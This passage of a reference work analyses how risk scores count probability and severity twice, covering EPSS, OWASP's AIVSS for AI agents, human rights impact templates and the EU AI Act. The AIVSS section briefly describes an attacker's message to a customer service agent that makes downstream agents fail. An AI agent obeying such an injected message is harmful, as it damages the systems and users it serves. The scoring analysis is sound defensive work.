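FIRST publishes likelihood separately from severity, in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). According to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, EPSS estimates the probability of observing any attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. It uses records of past attempts and information about each vulnerability. FIRST recommends EPSS when there is no other evidence of attacks. If an organisation knows that attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, that evidence should replace the estimate.

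EPSS covers only probability, so it is better combined with the CVSS impact ratings alone than with the full base score. Multiplying EPSS by the base score would count ease of attack twice, because the base score already includes it and attackers are presumably more likely to try a flaw that they can reach over the internet.

EPSS also measures the probability of an attempt against *anyone*, which is much higher than the probability that a particular company suffers harm. Suppose EPSS gives a flaw a probability of 0.60. If attackers do exploit it, there is a 5% chance that they try it on a certain company, and half of such attempts succeed. A successful attack costs €200,000. The company's expected loss over 30 days is

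0.60 × 0.05 × 0.5 × €200,000 = €3,000

Multiplying the EPSS figure directly by the cost gives €120,000, which is 40 times too high. This is a pairing error because it combines the probability of an attempt somewhere with the severity of a successful attack on this company.

The 30-day period can cause a similar mistake. If the chance of an attempt to exploit a flaw is 10% in each 30-day period, and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is about 72%. An assessor who enters 10% in a matrix that uses annual probabilities would choose a probability level that is much too low.

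### A score for AI agents

OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, has extended CVSS to AI agents with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and the security company Spektion still listed it as current in mid-2026.

OWASP argues that the same flaw can do more damage in an agent than in an ordinary program. If a flaw exposes a database, an agent may be able to read the contents and email them to a competitor on its own. AIVSS therefore starts with the CVSS version 4.0 score and adds an "uplift" for what the agent can do.

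Assessors rate ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1, so their sum ranges from 0 to 10. The factors are:

- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- control through ordinary language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- decisions that are hard to trace
- memory
- the ability to change identity
- work with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

The formulas are:

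uplift = (10 − base score) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed instructions exist, and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial defences, and 0.67 for strong ones. The resulting score has the same levels as CVSS, from Low to Critical.

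In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker's message to a customer service agent makes other agents further along the chain fail. The base score is 7.1 and the factor sum is 8. With a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation, the uplift is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 2.25, and the total of 9.35 rounds to 9.4, which is Critical. With a multiplier of 0.50, the same failure with the same consequences has an uplift of 1.16 and a score of 8.3, which is High.

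Applying the mitigation factor as well gives these scores:

| Evidence of an exploit | Weak or no defences | Partial defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks or a demonstration | 9.4 (Critical) | 7.8 (High) | 6.3 (Medium) |
| No known exploit | 8.3 (High) | 6.9 (Medium) | 5.5 (Medium) |

The score is a sensible guide to which flaw to repair first. But OWASP calls the levels "severity bands", which could lead an organisation to put the score on the severity axis of its own matrix. If the organisation then gives the flaw a low likelihood because nobody has exploited it and the defences are strong, it counts both facts twice.

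Anthropic's early draft of a severity scale for safeguard failures (2026) also combines both kinds of information. It adds scores for what an attacker gains and for how easily the attacker can obtain and use it.

### How the threat multiplier works in practice

OWASP sets the multiplier almost as high for a demonstration as for real attacks, on the grounds that attackers can quickly turn a demonstration against an AI agent into a working attack, partly with the help of other AI systems. This argument is about probability and may well be right. However, the multiplier affects only the uplift, so the same evidence matters much more for some flaws than for others.

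In OWASP's example with a base score of 9.4 and a factor sum of 9, replacing 0.97 with 0.50 lowers the AIVSS score only from 9.9 to 9.7. Another OWASP example has a base score of 2.1 and an AIVSS score of 7.1, which implies a factor sum of 6.5. The same change lowers its AIVSS score to 4.7 and its rating from High to Medium. Yet the lack of a known exploit isn't obviously stronger evidence against an attack in one case than in the other.

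The threat multiplier also has the same three levels as exploit maturity in CVSS. OWASP's examples avoid an overlap by starting from base scores. If an assessor instead starts with a CVSS score that already includes current threats, the lack of an exploit lowers the result twice before it enters a matrix.

### Agent factors that overlap with impact

Severity can also be counted twice. OWASP tells assessors to consider every system that an agent can reach, through its tools or through other agents, when they rate the impact in CVSS. The assessors then rate the agent's access to tools and its work with other agents again in the factor sum. In the customer service example, the failure of other agents raises the impact rating and also brings the factor for work with other agents to its maximum of 1.

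Leaving out the factors for tools and other agents would lower the sum from 8 to 6.5 and the AIVSS score from 9.4 to 8.9, which would change the rating from Critical to High. This may lower the score too much, because these factors could also capture damage that the CVSS ratings miss. OWASP has no rule for separating what these factors add from what the base score already contains.

Adding the uplift also means that a flaw with no impact can be rated High. Such a flaw has a base score of 0, but in an agent with a factor sum of 8, the formula would give it 10 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 7.76, which rounds to 7.8. Its expected loss would be zero, because expected loss is probability multiplied by severity.

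The uplift also puts many different flaws at the same level. OWASP's ten examples have base scores from 2.1 to 9.4, with three rated Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, so users shouldn't average them and should treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equivalent. Users who follow that advice can't rank the seven Critical flaws by score. OWASP is also working on decision trees to help organisations choose what to do about each flaw, much as the car industry replaced multiplication with a priority table.

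### What the mitigation factor combines

OWASP says that a good defence can reduce exploitability, impact or both, but the AIVSS formula has only one mitigation factor. A filter that stops most attacks and a limit on the damage from each attack can both get a factor of 0.67, so the final score doesn't show which one the organisation has. In a matrix, the filter should lower likelihood and the damage limit should lower severity.

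Assessors can also count one defence in two places. Suppose the organisation in the customer service example requires a person to approve every action. This lowers the factor for acting without approval from 1 to 0, so the factor sum falls to 7 and the score to 9.1, which is still Critical. If the assessor also counts the approval step as a partial mitigation, the score drops to 7.5, which is High. The approval step has then lowered the score twice, as the radiologist's check could in the X-ray example.

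The size of the reduction is also a judgment. OWASP chose 0.67 as the minimum because it believes no defence can fully remove the risk from unpredictable agents, and it calls the figure provisional until organisations report how well their defences work. A defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 would reduce expected loss by 99% but the score by only a third. The reduction can still be large enough to hide a severe harm. OWASP calls the CVSS score a "floor" for the risk, but strong defences lower the customer service example from a base score of 7.1 to 6.3.

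No flaw with strong defences can score above 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, so none can be High or Critical. One of OWASP's examples is an agent that shuts off a city's water supply after receiving false data. It scores 9.2 without defences and 6.1 with strong ones. A Medium priority may be appropriate if the defences make a shutdown very unlikely, but they don't make a shutdown less harmful if it happens. OWASP allows assessors to record the inputs alongside the final score. An organisation that wants to use a matrix can then take severity from the impact ratings and what the agent could do after a successful attack, and use the evidence about exploits and preventive defences only for likelihood.

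## Severity in human rights assessments of AI

A human rights assessment is about people, whereas security scores describe damage to computer systems, so the assessment also has to record how many people an AI system could harm. Some templates put that number under severity and others put it under likelihood. Either can work, but an assessor who takes severity from one template and likelihood from another may count the same people twice. This mistake is easier to make because "scale" and "gravity" each have more than one meaning.

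### Scale, scope and gravity

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the main international standard for how companies should avoid harming human rights. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012) divides the severity of an impact into three parts. Scale is how serious the harm is, scope is how many people it affects, and irremediability is how hard it is to restore those people to their earlier situation or an equivalent one. Money counts as a remedy only if it achieves this, as it might for unpaid wages but never for a death. Any one of the three can make an impact severe.

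"Scale" is a confusing term because in ordinary English a "large-scale" harm is one that affects many people. In the UN's sense, wrongfully imprisoning one person is large in scale and small in scope, while paying a million people their benefits a day late is the reverse. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework, in *Severe Human Rights Impact*, defines scale as "gravity", which is clearer, at least in English. French safety engineers use *gravité* for severity as a whole, including in their version of FMEA. If an engineer has already raised an accident's *gravité* because it would injure many people, a human rights team that adds a separate score for scope counts those people twice.

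Environmental and social assessments use yet another set of terms. Götzmann, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Rights Impact Assessment Guidance and Toolbox*, a handbook from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, compare the two vocabularies:

| What the term describes | UN guidance | Environmental and social assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the harm | Scale or gravity | Intensity |
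| Number of people | Scope | Extent or scale |
| Difficulty of repairing the harm | Irremediability | Mitigability or irreplaceability |
| Overall rating | Severity, without probability | Significance, with probability |

The last row matters most for double counting. Suppose an environmental team gives the possible pollution of a village well only moderate "significance", partly because a leak is unlikely. If a human rights team copies that rating into its severity column and then rates the likelihood as low, the low probability reduces the result twice. The number of people affected can also be misread. An environmental report may call the pollution "small-scale" because only 40 people use the well, and a reader who knows the UN's terms may conclude that it wouldn't make them very ill.

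Severity also depends on who suffers the harm. Götzmann and colleagues give the example of a company that causes the death of one farm animal, which is much worse for a family whose only income comes from that animal than for a farmer with 100. An assessor can legitimately rate the family's loss as more severe, because the loss itself does more damage.

### The Alan Turing Institute's template

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the European Union, asked the UK's Alan Turing Institute to design an assessment method for AI. In the resulting proposal, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, calculate a preliminary risk index for each possible harm:

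severity = gravity + number of people

risk index = severity + likelihood

Gravity is 1 for minor or moderate harm, 2 for serious (temporary) harm, 3 for critical (lasting) harm and 4 for catastrophic harm, such as death, irreversible injury or loss of liberty. The number of people affected adds 0.5 for up to 10,000 people, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more. Likelihood runs from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely). An index of up to 5 is low, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

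In the sample report, discrimination has a gravity of 3, a people score of 1 and a likelihood of 2, so its index is 6, which is moderate. A threat to life or to physical or mental integrity has a gravity of 4 and the same other scores, so its index is 7, which is high. Leslie and colleagues add the scores because they regard the levels as roughly logarithmic, like those in the International Maritime Organization's matrix. But they don't apply their thresholds consistently. They describe a serious harm that is likely and affects up to 10,000 people as high risk, although its index is 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate.

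The template keeps probability out of the severity score, but two features could still cause problems. Assessors rate gravity for the worst case, so combining it with the likelihood of any discrimination at all would pair the severity of one outcome with the probability of another. The descriptions of the likelihood levels also use the word "risk". "Likely", for example, means that "the risk of adverse impact is high" and that the harm is probable. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, objects that risk already includes severity, so an assessor following this wording could let severity influence both scores.

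Leslie and colleagues leave remediability for a later, more detailed stage, when the people who may be harmed can contribute. But their gravity levels already depend on how long a harm lasts. Mantelero criticises this fixed link, because a harm can be irreversible without being catastrophic. The link could also lead a team to count irreversibility twice, first by rating an injury as catastrophic because it is irreversible, and later by adding a score for irreversibility.

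### Mantelero's template

Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, proposes his own model for the fundamental rights assessments that the EU AI Act requires of some organisations. It divides the two axes differently:

| | Turing template | Mantelero's template |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Gravity and number of people | Gravity and the effort needed to reverse the harm |
| Likelihood | Probability | Probability and exposure |

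Exposure is the extent to which a system could affect the people at risk from it. Mantelero therefore treats how many people could be affected as part of likelihood, though he measures this as a share of the relevant group rather than as an absolute number. If an AI system allocates aid to families with three or more children, the relevant group is those families, not the whole population. If a facial recognition system is less accurate for people who aren't white because its training images showed mainly white faces, the relevant group is the people it recognises less accurately, not everyone who walks past the camera.

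He prefers shares because a head count can hide harm to a small group. In his example, a national health system uses AI that discriminates against everyone with a certain rare disease. Only 5,000 people have the disease, so the Turing template gives its lowest score for the number of people affected, even though the system may harm the entire group. Götzmann and colleagues make a related point about ten impacts that each affect five people out of 100. Each impact looks small, but the same five people, perhaps all from one minority, may suffer all ten.

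Shares have the opposite weakness, because they ignore the size of the group. A system that harms half of a group of 20 has the same exposure as one that harms half of a group of two million, although the second has far greater scope under the UN's definition. Placing exposure under likelihood also makes a "high" likelihood ambiguous, since it can mean that a harm is probable or widespread. Suppose one system has a 90% chance of harming 10% of a group, and another has a 10% chance of harming 90% of the same group. A matrix that treats probability and exposure alike would give both the same likelihood. Under the UN guidance, the second system's harm is more severe because it would affect nine times as many people if it occurred.

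Mantelero uses words such as "low" and "very high" instead of numbers, which avoids Krisper's objection to arithmetic with ordinal ratings. One matrix combines gravity with effort, another combines probability with exposure, and a third combines the two results. Each right has its own rating, so good data protection can't make up for discrimination. He recommends four levels on each axis, partly so that assessors can't default to a middle level, but he wants experts to adapt the matrix to each case. Two competent teams could therefore design different matrices and reach different conclusions about the same system. The evidence that the model works in practice is also thin, consisting of positive feedback from three expert workshops between 2022 and 2024.

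His model has its own overlap within severity. He notes that assessors usually judge gravity by a violation's intensity, consequences and duration. An irreversible harm lasts indefinitely, so it can raise severity twice, through duration in the gravity rating and again through the effort rating.

He also follows other human rights assessments in assuming that mitigation lowers only likelihood, because making a violation less severe would mean accepting that some of it remains. This rule prevents assessors from using one safeguard to lower both ratings. However, it fits poorly with his own effort rating, because some safeguards make harm easier to undo. In his example of a reversible harm, a classroom robot uses discriminatory language, and the teacher can step in and put things right.

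### A million people and a 1% error rate

Severity assessments can go wrong when they count the number of people affected. For example, if an AI system judges 1,000,000 benefit claims, each from a different person, and has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, it will wrong about 10,000 people. If the errors are independent, the total will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300.

An assessor can describe this correctly in two ways. One is to say that 1,000,000 people each have a 1% chance of a wrongful rejection. The other is to say that about 10,000 wrongful rejections are almost certain. The mistakes come from mixing the two descriptions. The last column of this table applies the Turing template and assumes that a wrongful rejection is a critical harm, with a gravity of 3:

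| People counted under severity | Likelihood | Implied number of people wronged | Turing index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1%, for each person | 10,000 | 3 + 1.5 + 1 = 5.5 (moderate) |
| 10,000 | Almost certain, for the whole group | 10,000 | 3 + 0.5 + 4 = 7.5 (high) |
| 1,000,000 | Almost certain | 1,000,000 | 3 + 1.5 + 4 = 8.5 (very high) |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5 (low) |

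The third row contains a pairing error. It combines the severity of wronging everyone with the probability of wronging someone, which overstates the harm a hundredfold. The fourth row understates the harm a hundredfold because the assessor double counts the 1%, using it first to get from 1,000,000 people to 10,000 and then again as the likelihood.

An assessor who follows the Turing template literally also arrives at the third row. The assessor estimates how many people the system would affect, directly or indirectly, if the project grew as planned, which is everyone whose claim the system judges. The assessor then estimates how likely the harm is to occur, and with a million claims it is almost certain to occur to somebody. Leslie and colleagues could reply that the index is deliberately cautious and is only used to decide how much scrutiny and consultation a project needs, so an overstatement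 mainly creates extra work. That is a fair defence of using the index as a first filter, but a poor reason to use it later to compare this system with another whose assessors counted only the people wronged.

Even the two correct descriptions get different levels. Dividing the number of people by 100 lowers the people score by 1 point, while raising the likelihood from 1% to near certainty adds 3 points to the likelihood score. The levels would agree only if multiplying the number of people or the likelihood by the same factor added the same number of points, and the template doesn't assign percentages to its likelihood levels.

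"A 1% error rate" can also describe a different kind of risk. A faulty software update might have a 1% chance of making the system reject every claim. The expected number of people wronged is again 10,000, but there is a 99% chance that nobody is wronged and a 1% chance that a million people are. Here the correct severity is 1,000,000 people and the correct likelihood is 1%. Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios would distinguish this risk from the steady stream of errors, whereas the average is the same for both.

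Combining the two templates can produce the same double counting as in the fourth row. Suppose a team takes severity from the Turing template, reads "affected" as "harmed", and takes likelihood from Mantelero. If the error rate rises from 1% to 10%, the number of people harmed rises tenfold, from 10,000 to 100,000. This increase raises both severity, through the number of people harmed, and likelihood, through exposure. If both axes were exact and the team multiplied them, the risk would appear to rise a hundredfold.

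Leslie and colleagues saw this problem. They based their likelihood levels partly on an earlier paper by Mantelero and Esposito, but they removed exposure because their template already counts people under severity. The team could still combine the templates by entering all 1,000,000 people under severity and the 1% only as exposure, which together give 10,000 people wronged. It would have to leave the 1% out of probability, because counting it twice would imply that only 100 people were wronged.

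### What the Council of Europe adopted

The Council of Europe's non-binding *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains the methodology its Committee of Ministers approved in February 2025 and the first set of supporting materials, approved a year later. It divides severity into scale (also called "gravity"), scope and reversibility, as the UN does, and keeps probability separate. It doesn't adopt the Turing formula, and lets authorities and project teams combine the ratings with numbers, a matrix or written rules.

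The final text also classifies exposure differently from Mantelero. Their definitions are similar, the proportion of a group that a system harms, but he treats exposure as part of likelihood, while the Council of Europe treats it as part of scope and therefore of severity. A team that combined this version of severity with Mantelero's likelihood would count exposure twice. In the benefits example, suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 people wronged belong to a group of 12,000 disabled claimants. That group's exposure is 75%, compared with 1% for claimants as a whole. The team should record the 75% because it indicates probable discrimination, but only on one axis.

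Scope in this version also includes how long the impacts last and whether the people affected are vulnerable. Assessors consider vulnerability again under scale, by asking whether some people would suffer more, and under reversibility, by asking whether some would find it harder to recover. These are different effects, and a disabled claimant who loses benefits may experience all of them. But an assessor who raises all three ratings just because "the claimants are vulnerable" has counted one fact three times.

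Leaving the formula open avoids the arbitrary numbers of the Turing template but makes results from different organisations hard to compare. It also lets each organisation decide how much probability should matter, and the new guidance is less strict about this than the UN's. Under the Council of Europe's approach, a team may skip the remaining steps if the impacts it has identified are "insignificant or unlikely". Read literally, this would let a team stop after finding a severe but unlikely harm.

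### Why severity can outweigh probability

The UN accepts that risk normally depends on both severity and probability, but it makes severity the "predominant factor" when human rights are at stake. A low probability alone doesn't justify giving less priority to a severe impact. A company still has to address all its impacts on human rights, and it ranks them only to decide which to address first when it can't address them all at once.

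Part of the reason is that delay can make harm permanent. The United Nations gives the example of workers who lose their jobs unfairly. If the company waits too long to give them their jobs back, doing so becomes harder because they may have moved away to find other work. A company that postpones action on a repairable harm can correct its mistake later, but it can't reverse a death.

Another argument against relying on expected loss is that it averages across people, so many small losses can outweigh the ruin of one person, and good outcomes for everyone else can hide that person's harm. Rights belong to individuals, and someone imprisoned because of a faulty algorithm is no better off because it was right about a million others. Leslie and colleagues similarly reject the idea that a cost-benefit calculation can capture human rights risks.

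Giving severity extra weight differs from double counting because it changes how a formula combines the two ratings without changing the ratings. For rare harms, it also has the opposite effect to double counting. The table uses the two harms from the start of this reference, a common, mild one and a rare, severe one, and gives severity more weight by taking the square root of the probability. The square root is only an illustration, and no human rights body recommends it.

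| | Probability (p) | Severity (s) | Double counting (p² × s) | Expected loss (p × s) | Extra weight on severity (√p × s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Harm B | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

The extra weight moves the rare disaster further ahead instead of hiding it. Readers can see the weighting and remove it if they disagree, because the formula is public and both original ratings are still on record, whereas they can't reverse the change when an assessor has quietly lowered a severity rating.

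Warwickshire council in England uses a simpler version:

risk score = likelihood × impact + impact

With ratings from 1 to 5, a rare disaster (likelihood 1, impact 5) scores 10 and a frequent nuisance (likelihood 5, impact 1) scores 6. Plain multiplication would score both 5. The formula is equivalent to impact × (likelihood + 1), so raising the likelihood from 1 to 5 triples the score, whereas plain multiplication would increase it fivefold. The formula doesn't prevent double counting. If an assessor lowers the disaster's impact to 3 because it is rare, its score falls to 6, the same as the nuisance. Krisper's objection to arithmetic with ordinal ratings also applies here, and adding the impact exactly once needs a justification from outside the formula.

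Mantelero makes a similar objection to the Turing template, in which severity can contribute up to 6 points and likelihood only up to 4. Leslie and colleagues justify the difference by citing the UN's view that severity is predominant, but Mantelero replies that this doesn't explain why the ratio should be 6 to 4. The extra weight may also be smaller than it looks. Gravity and likelihood both run from 1 to 4, so for the same number of people a step in one counts as much as a step in the other. If up to 10,000 people are affected, an unlikely catastrophe that threatens their lives scores 4 for gravity, 0.5 for the number of people and 1 for likelihood, a total of 5.5. A very likely minor harm also scores 5.5 (1 + 0.5 + 4), which is hard to reconcile with the UN guidance. However, assessors using the template are expected to check with experts and stakeholders that the catastrophe really is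 unlikely.

The UN's rule also has a weakness, because if probability never lowered a priority, far-fetched ways for an AI system to cause a death would rank above harms that happen every day. The Dutch government's template comes close to this position by setting conditions for using an algorithm according to how seriously the algorithm interferes with a fundamental right. Mantelero considers the template incomplete because it leaves out the probability of that interference.

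Götzmann and colleagues offer a more workable sequence, in which assessors consider probability when they choose which impacts to examine, leave it out when they rate severity, and return to it when they decide the order of protective measures. The first step needs a threshold for what is too unlikely to examine, and setting that threshold takes as much judgment as choosing the "worst credible outcome" in military safety. Neither use of probability changes a severity rating, so neither is double counting.

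## The definition of risk in the EU AI Act and its standards

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, uses the same definition of risk for physical injuries and violations of rights. Article 3(2), in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as a "combination" of the probability of a harm and its severity. Article 3 contains 68 definitions but does not define "harm" or "severity". The Act therefore separates probability from severity but does not explain how to rate either.

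### What "combination" leaves open

Like the AI Act, other EU product law stays close to the wording of ISO/IEC Guide 51. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* quotes the general product safety regulation of 2023, whose definition of risk combines the probability of "a hazard causing harm" with the severity of that harm. Product safety mostly deals with injuries, which engineers can count. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that it is hard to write equally precise standards for discrimination, invasion of privacy and other non-physical harms.

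If the Act had defined risk as a *product*, halving the probability would exactly offset doubling the severity. "Combination" sets no such exchange rate. Suppose that system A has a probability of 0.1 of causing a harm of size 100, and system B has a probability of 0.001 of causing a harm of size 10,000. All of these rules combine probability and severity:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply probability by severity | A and B are equal |
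| Rank by severity and use probability only to break ties | B is the greater risk |
| Ignore harms with a probability below 1%, then multiply | A is the greater risk |

A combination of probability and severity can also use words or a matrix, which helps with harms that nobody can price, such as a wrongful arrest. But a company and a regulator can agree on every probability and severity rating and still disagree about the risk, because they can combine the ratings differently.

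This freedom covers the rule, not the ratings that go into it, so it doesn't excuse double counting.

### The NIST and ISO 31000 definitions

The US standards agency NIST, in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, describes risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Like "combination" in the EU definition, "composite" leaves open how the two are combined, but NIST uses the probability of an event where the EU uses the probability of a harm.

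Suppose a tool wrongly flags 1% of benefit claims as fraudulent, and one in ten of those claimants loses €5,000. If the assessor treats the wrongful flag as the event, its average consequence is €500 and the expected loss is 0.01 × €500 = €5 per claim. If the assessor starts from the harm, its probability is 0.001 and the expected loss is 0.001 × €5,000, which is also €5. A team that takes its consequences from a NIST assessment and its probability from an EU one would get 0.001 × €500 = €0.50, because it would have counted the one-in-ten chance of loss twice.

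ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management in organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad. Touzet and colleagues note that many experts object to including good outcomes, and they consider the standard less relevant to advanced AI because it focuses on risks to the organisation rather than to society.

The difference matters when a company reuses its existing risk register. Suppose its recruitment software rejects qualified disabled applicants, and the company has a 2% chance of a €1 million fine. Its expected cost is €20,000. If someone enters that figure as the severity in an EU assessment, it measures the company's loss instead of the harm to the applicants, and it already includes the probability of a fine.

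### Parliament's "significant risk"

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its amendments to the draft Act, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. One amendment defined "significant risk". In the text published by Digital Policy Alert, a risk is significant because of the combination of its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and its ability to affect one person, several people or a particular group.

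Several of these factors overlap. Parliament listed severity beside intensity, duration and the people affected without defining any of them, whereas the UN's human rights guidance counts the number of people as part of severity. An assessor could score one fact under several headings:

| Fact about a benefits system | Where an assessor could score it |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected claimants go without money for a year | Severity, intensity, duration |
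| The errors affect 5,000 people, all of them disabled | Severity, several people, particular group |
| Officials correct half of the errors before payments stop | Probability, and by mistake severity |

Parliament gave no formula for combining severity, intensity and duration, but suppose an assessor rates each from 1 to 3 and multiplies the ratings. If payments stop for a year instead of a week, raising duration from 1 to 3 triples the score. Raising severity and intensity from 1 to 3 as well, for the same reason, multiplies the original score by 27.

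The factors can be separated if severity means the kind of harm, such as pain or lost income, and intensity means how strong the harm is at any moment. Even then, "significant risk" builds on "risk", which already includes probability. Someone who takes a risk level from a matrix and then lowers it because the harm is improbable counts the probability twice.

The list of people affected is also too broad to separate serious risks from minor ones, because almost every harm affects an individual, several people or a group.

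The final Act doesn't contain this definition, although it still uses "significant risk". Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, criticised Parliament's approach for listing factors without a method for combining them. Removing the list eliminated the overlaps but didn't supply a method.

### The factors in Article 7(2)

A longer list survives in Article 7. The Act treats AI systems as high-risk if their intended use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, education and policing. The European Commission can add a use within those areas if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* sets out the eleven factors that the Commission has to consider. They include the system's purpose, the data it processes and its benefits. The other eight mostly bear on both probability and severity:

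| Factor | How it can affect probability | How it can affect severity |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of use | More uses create more chances of harm | More people may suffer harm |
| Autonomy and human override | A person may stop a harmful decision | A person may limit the damage |
| Past harm and documented concerns | They indicate how often harm occurs | They indicate how bad it was |
| Potential extent of harm | | Intensity, number of people, effect on a particular group |
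| Dependence on the outcome | People can't opt out | People have no alternative |
| Vulnerability and unequal power | People are less able to prevent harm | The same loss hurts them more |
| Reversibility | | Lasting harm is worse |
| Existing law | It may prevent harm | It may provide redress |

The factors in Article 7(2) overlap less than those in Parliament's definition, because intensity and the number of people affected fall under a single factor and severity isn't listed separately. But the Commission could still count one safeguard under several factors. If the law requires a caseworker to review every rejected benefit claim, for example, the Commission could count that review under both human override and existing law.

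The Act prevents a third count through its reversibility factor, under which the Commission may not treat an outcome as easily reversible if it harms health, safety or fundamental rights. Since Article 7 concerns only those harms, reversibility can rarely lower a rating. The rule stops the Commission from using reversibility to understate severity, but it also means that this factor treats an error that officials correct in a day the same as one that takes years to undo.

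The comparison with existing uses is the larger problem, because Article 7 doesn't specify a rule for combining probability and severity. Systems A and B above show that whether a risk is "at least as great" can depend entirely on that rule. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that no official document explains how lawmakers applied these criteria to choose the original list. Article 7 does require the Commission to consider the "magnitude and likelihood" of a system's benefits, so his complaint that the Act ignores benefits goes too far for that article.

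### Assessing scenarios instead of uses

Novelli and colleagues propose rating each system in the situation where people will use it. They borrow their method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and from later research that extended it. The assessor examines the hazard, the people and values exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the response, meaning existing safeguards. The assessor also considers whether problems add up, make each other worse or set each other off.

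One of their examples is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The hazards include poor training data and a model that nobody can inspect. Defendants and their right to a fair trial are exposed to these hazards, and poverty and ethnicity can make defendants more vulnerable. One possible response is to ban the use of postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity.

Likelihood then depends on the hazards and the response, while severity depends on the hazards, exposure and vulnerability. Hazards therefore affect both axes, which makes double counting easy. If poor data causes more wrong predictions, only the likelihood should rise. If it also causes larger errors, so that defendants spend longer in prison, a higher severity rating is justified too. The paper also lists judges' poor understanding of data under vulnerability, which feeds into severity. But a judge who accepts a wrong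 prediction makes the harm more likely, much as an inattentive radiologist does in the X-ray example.

A matrix converts the two ratings into the Act's four risk categories:

| Severity | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
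| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

This matrix handles rare, severe harms poorly. A 15% chance of a major harm is a Limited risk, while a 70% chance of a light harm is High, even though the major harm has the larger expected loss if it is more than about five times as bad. A 15% chance of a serious harm is only Minimal, the same category as spam filters. The probability bands are 20 percentage points wide, like those of the NASA scale, so a 19% chance and a one-in-a-million chance fall in the same column. Double counting matters especially in the first column, where lowering a harm from major to serious moves the system from Limited to Minimal. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that others might fill in the cells differently.

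They then check whether the category is proportionate, using a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

weight = (I × Wₓ) / (C × Wᵧ)

I is how much the category's restrictions interfere with the system's purpose, and C is how important it is to protect the competing value in this scenario. Wₓ and Wᵧ are the general weights of the purpose and the competing value. For the reoffending software, the authors rate the interference from a ban at 16 and the other three variables at 4, so the result is 64/16 = 4. They accept results from 1 to 4. If C were 2, the result would be 8 and the ban would be too strict. C already reflects the size of the risk, including its probability, so an assessor shouldn't lower C again because the harm is unlikely.

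The numbers are illustrative, and the authors admit that detailed scenarios could complicate enforcement and discourage investment at first. They suggest that EU institutions specify the main risk factors for each area, which would leave companies less to decide.

### Fixed categories and rights that resist grading

Ebers, whose research had support from the technology industry group CCIA Europe, makes the more basic objection that a list of uses decides the risk of typical cases before anyone examines a particular system, and so is not a risk assessment. A tool that finds duplicate records can fall under Annex III because of where an organisation uses it, and its provider then has to show that it qualifies for an exemption. The Act requires a risk management system only for systems already classified as high-risk, so in Ebers's view providers mostly reduce risks that the law has identified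 for them.

He is right that the list doesn't measure risk, but a fixed list has the advantage that a company can't escape the high-risk category by marking down the severity of an unlikely harm. Neither the severity rating nor the probability rating determines whether a use is on the list. The safety classes for medical software limit optimistic assumptions in a similar way. Novelli and colleagues also accept that broad categories are easier to approve and monitor than individual scenarios.

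Ebers doubts that severity ratings suit fundamental rights. He argues that an action either violates a right or doesn't, so nobody can rank violations on a smooth scale from trivial to serious. This is a good reason not to excuse a violation because its score is low, but a weaker reason not to rate severity. Ten years of wrongful detention do much more damage than one day, even though both are illegal. KASTEL's *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a research project on the Act, describes the same tension between a definition that implies numbers and rights that call for qualitative judgment.

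He also criticises the Act's term "systemic risk", which covers certain large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. He argues that it concerns effects on the market or society, not the probability of a particular harm. But the Act defines it as a kind of "risk", so the definition in Article 3(2), which includes probability, arguably still applies.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

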